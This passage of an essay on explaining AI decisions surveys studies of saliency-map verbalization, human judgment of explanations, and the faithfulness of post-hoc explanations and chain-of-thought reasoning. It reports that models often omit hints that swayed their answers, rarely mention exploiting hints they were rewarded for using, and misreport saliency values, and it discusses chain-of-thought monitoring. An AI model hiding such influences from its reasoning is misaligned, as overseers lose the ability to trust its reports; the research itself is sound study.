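A language model can also describe a saliency map, which at least comes from the network itself. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, tested this with two classifiers, one that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and one that sorted news articles into four topics. They used Integrated Gradients to give each word a value and presented the values in several ways, including an ordinary heatmap and a sentence template that a program filled in with the most important words. They also gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the text with a value after each word and asked it to explain the classifier's answer.

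Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed the classifier's answers from the texts and explanations. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how easy each explanation was to understand.

| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News articles: correct guesses | 80% | 80% | 78% |
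| News articles: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found GPT-3.5's explanations easiest to understand in both tasks, but guessed the classifier's answer more accurately with them only for film reviews. Even that advantage may come from leaked information, since GPT-3.5 was given the classifier's answer before it wrote the explanations. Feldhus and colleagues removed the answer and close synonyms from the text, but other phrases could still have revealed it.

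GPT-3.5 also misreported the maps. It described "group" and "growth" as important in one article, though they had some of the lowest values. It replaced "good premise" with "bad premise" in a review, and it sometimes confused a negative value with a negative opinion. A current model would probably copy words and numbers more reliably.

A better model would still have the other problem, which is that the extra information does not come from the map. The template sentences are faithful to the map by design, but they contain no more information than it does. People valued the context in GPT-3.5's text, such as the remark that certain words go with positive emotions. GPT-3.5 supplied this context from its general knowledge, and nothing in the map shows that the classifier made the same association.

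### Judging answers with highlighting or text

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared highlighting and text as aids for checking answers. They first collected 156 explanations from 40 people, who answered questions about short passages and justified their answers either by highlighting part of the passage (74 explanations) or in their own words (82).

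Of the 82 texts, 60 merely copied or paraphrased the passage, often with a pointer such as "in the third sentence". Only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with an alternative. One contrasting explanation was for a question about the highest fees for day pupils at British private schools. The correct answer was £21,000, and the participant explained that the higher figure in the passage, £27,000, was for boarders. This addresses the alternative that a reader would probably have in mind.

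People who were free to write any explanation therefore mostly pointed to the relevant part of the passage. This makes sense for these questions because the answer always appeared there, so a reader could check it just by finding the right sentence.

In the second part, 136 other people judged whether answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and all the participants believed that an AI system had produced them. Some participants saw the human highlighting or texts as explanations, and others saw one of two kinds of saliency map for BERT, an older language model. Another group saw explanations by ChatGPT, and two control groups saw no explanations.

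The groups' performance did not differ significantly. On average, the groups without explanations did better than those with ChatGPT's text, human highlighting or one of the two kinds of saliency map. People with Integrated Gradients maps gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust but scored highest. Across all groups, people who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations generally did worse.

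Some of this follows from the design, since distrust helps when half of the answers are wrong. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the unusual task of explaining why each answer was correct, even when it wasn't, and ChatGPT had not produced the answers itself. The results show the danger of text that defends a given answer, but not how useful a language model would be if it were free to disagree.

Participants also found the human highlighting more helpful than the machine maps. The two overlapped by only 21%, and the human highlighting did not come from BERT's computation. Readers evidently judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, which doesn't tell them whether it matches what the model did.

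### Explaining an answer afterwards

When a language model explains its answer afterwards, it generates new text that fits the question and the answer, but this text need not describe what produced the answer. Asking the model is therefore not necessarily safer than using a saliency map. People have a similar problem, like the subjects in Polanyi's example who anticipated the shocks but named the wrong syllables.

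Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, summarises a way to measure how faithful a model's explanation is to its decision. An attribution method computes how much each part of the input affected the decision and how much it affected the explanation. If the two sets of scores roughly agree, the explanation counts as faithful.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and generates the explanation that the applicant's income is too low. If changing the postcode would change the decision but hardly affect the explanation, while changing the income would change the explanation but hardly affect the decision, then the two depend mainly on different inputs. The applicant would then have good reason to doubt that a higher income would help.

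Admoni reports that this agreement is largely unrelated to a model's accuracy, so accuracy is no reason to trust a model's explanations. She also found that training can improve the agreement without making the answers worse. However, the measure depends on the attribution method and shares its difficulties. It also compares only which inputs mattered, so it can miss an explanation that mentions the switch but gets the rule wrong.

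### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can then depend on this text, which is impossible when the explanation is written afterwards. The text may still leave out something that affected the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain option. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should acknowledge it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful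 reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions on academic subjects and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. This total is consistent with each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint.

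ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. The type of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

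These figures depend on how one decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young mainly used a search for typical phrases, followed by a panel of three language models. In related work on the same cases, he found that three ways of classifying the texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more than they would by chance. Still, the choice of classifier can't explain the range between models, which is far too large.

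Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, compared with about 28.6% of the answer texts. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. However, final answers are usually shorter, so they omit more, and a keyword may show only that the model discussed the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

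Acknowledging a planted hint is also a fairly easy test, because the researcher knows what to look for. A model that passes may still misreport how it weighed the rest of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in the answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must then be a rationalisation or a mistake. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but were not entirely faithful.

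### Text for the model and text for the reader

Even faithful reasoning may be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the reasoning that works best for a model is also the clearest to people. They used questions about events that overlap in time, and each question came with a set of facts that contained the answer.

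In one study, researchers trained four small language models on correct answers accompanied by different kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of it, and correct reasoning that a simple program produced by extracting the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on the original reasoning. The program's reasoning was among the least effective, even though it was correct.

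People had the opposite preference. For each kind of reasoning, 25 participants read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5:

| | Original reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages, since the median of whole-number ratings would be a whole or half number. The pattern is clear either way. Raw reasoning in plain English was mentally demanding, so words alone do not keep the mental load as low as Kambhampati and colleagues expected symbols to. Choosing which facts to include also matters, and the program's reasoning contained only the relevant ones.

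Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use the original reasoning to improve models and give people separate explanations. Those explanations would be easier to read but less closely connected to the model's computation. In the study, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini explain answers that DeepSeek-R1 had given, and told it that it had answered the question itself. They measured whether the text seemed consistent with the facts, but not whether it matched what any model had computed. Optimising a system for these ratings would favour a clear account of how one could reach the answer over a muddled account of how the model reached it.

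### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

A reader may not need reasoning that mirrors every part of a model's computation. Young attributes this point to Baker and colleagues, who argue that even an unfaithful chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring the model. For monitoring, it is enough that the text tends to look different when the model does something its developers should worry about.

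Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The model's text would be very useful to someone who only wanted to know when a hint had misled the model, although it is unfaithful most of the time when the hint helps.

Reading explanations from many tasks also makes a shortcut easier to detect. Suppose a model relies on a forbidden shortcut in ten tasks, and each explanation has a 40% chance of revealing it. If the omissions are independent, the chance that at least one explanation reveals the shortcut is $1-0.6^{10}$, or about 99%. A developer who reads all ten would almost certainly discover the habit, while a loan applicant who receives a single decision would have only a 40% chance of learning the real reason for it.

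The reply is weaker for behaviour that training encourages. Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. At a rate of 2%, the chance of at least one mention in ten tasks is only 18%. The omissions may also be systematic, in which case even a thousand tasks might not produce a mention. We therefore have to establish how well the text warns of each kind of fault separately.

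### Tying text to the computation

A faithful saliency map reflects what the network computed, but it shows little more than which locations in the input mattered. Text can state conditions, goals and alternatives, but a language model can write about these even if they had no effect on its decision.

The hint experiments show how saliency maps and written reasoning could complement each other. In every case that Young counted as influenced, the answer was different without the hint, so an occlusion map made by covering the whole hint should have highlighted it, even when the reasoning never mentioned it. The map would not have shown whether the model deferred to the user or took the hint as evidence, which the reasoning could explain. If the map and the reasoning disagreed, the reader would at least have a reason to be suspicious.

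Researchers can also check a model's written reasoning by altering it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which they cut the text short or inserted errors, then checked whether the answer changed. Often it did not, so the model could not have depended much on that part of the text. Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests compare outputs without examining the model's internal workings. For example, a model might ignore an inserted error because it noticed the error, even if it generally relies on its reasoning.

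For agents, Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each statement in a summary so that the reader can see the behaviour it describes, but they have not tested this. The clips would probably help people reject invented behaviour, such as frequently checking for walls, if no clip showed it. They would be less useful for checking the reasons given for real behaviour, because a clip of the agent stepping on the switch before it pushes the box fits almost any explanation of why it went there.

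Checking a reason requires changing the situation, as Atrey and colleagues did with the Atari games. If, according to a summary, the agent visits the switch to turn it on, a researcher could start the game with the switch already on. An agent that responds to the switch's state should go straight to the box, while one that has merely learned to visit that cell would still step on it and turn the switch off.

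A simulator can check an explanation that describes the task rather than the agent. For example, a language model could propose that pushing requires the switch to be on, and the sampling method of Sreedharan and colleagues could then test that claim, regardless of how fluent it sounds.

Text is most closely linked to computation when the computer executes the text itself. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the system got from the translated question to the answer, but not of why the model translated the question that way. The method suits rules, sums and schedules, but it covers only the explicit part of a task that mixes implicit and explicit knowledge.
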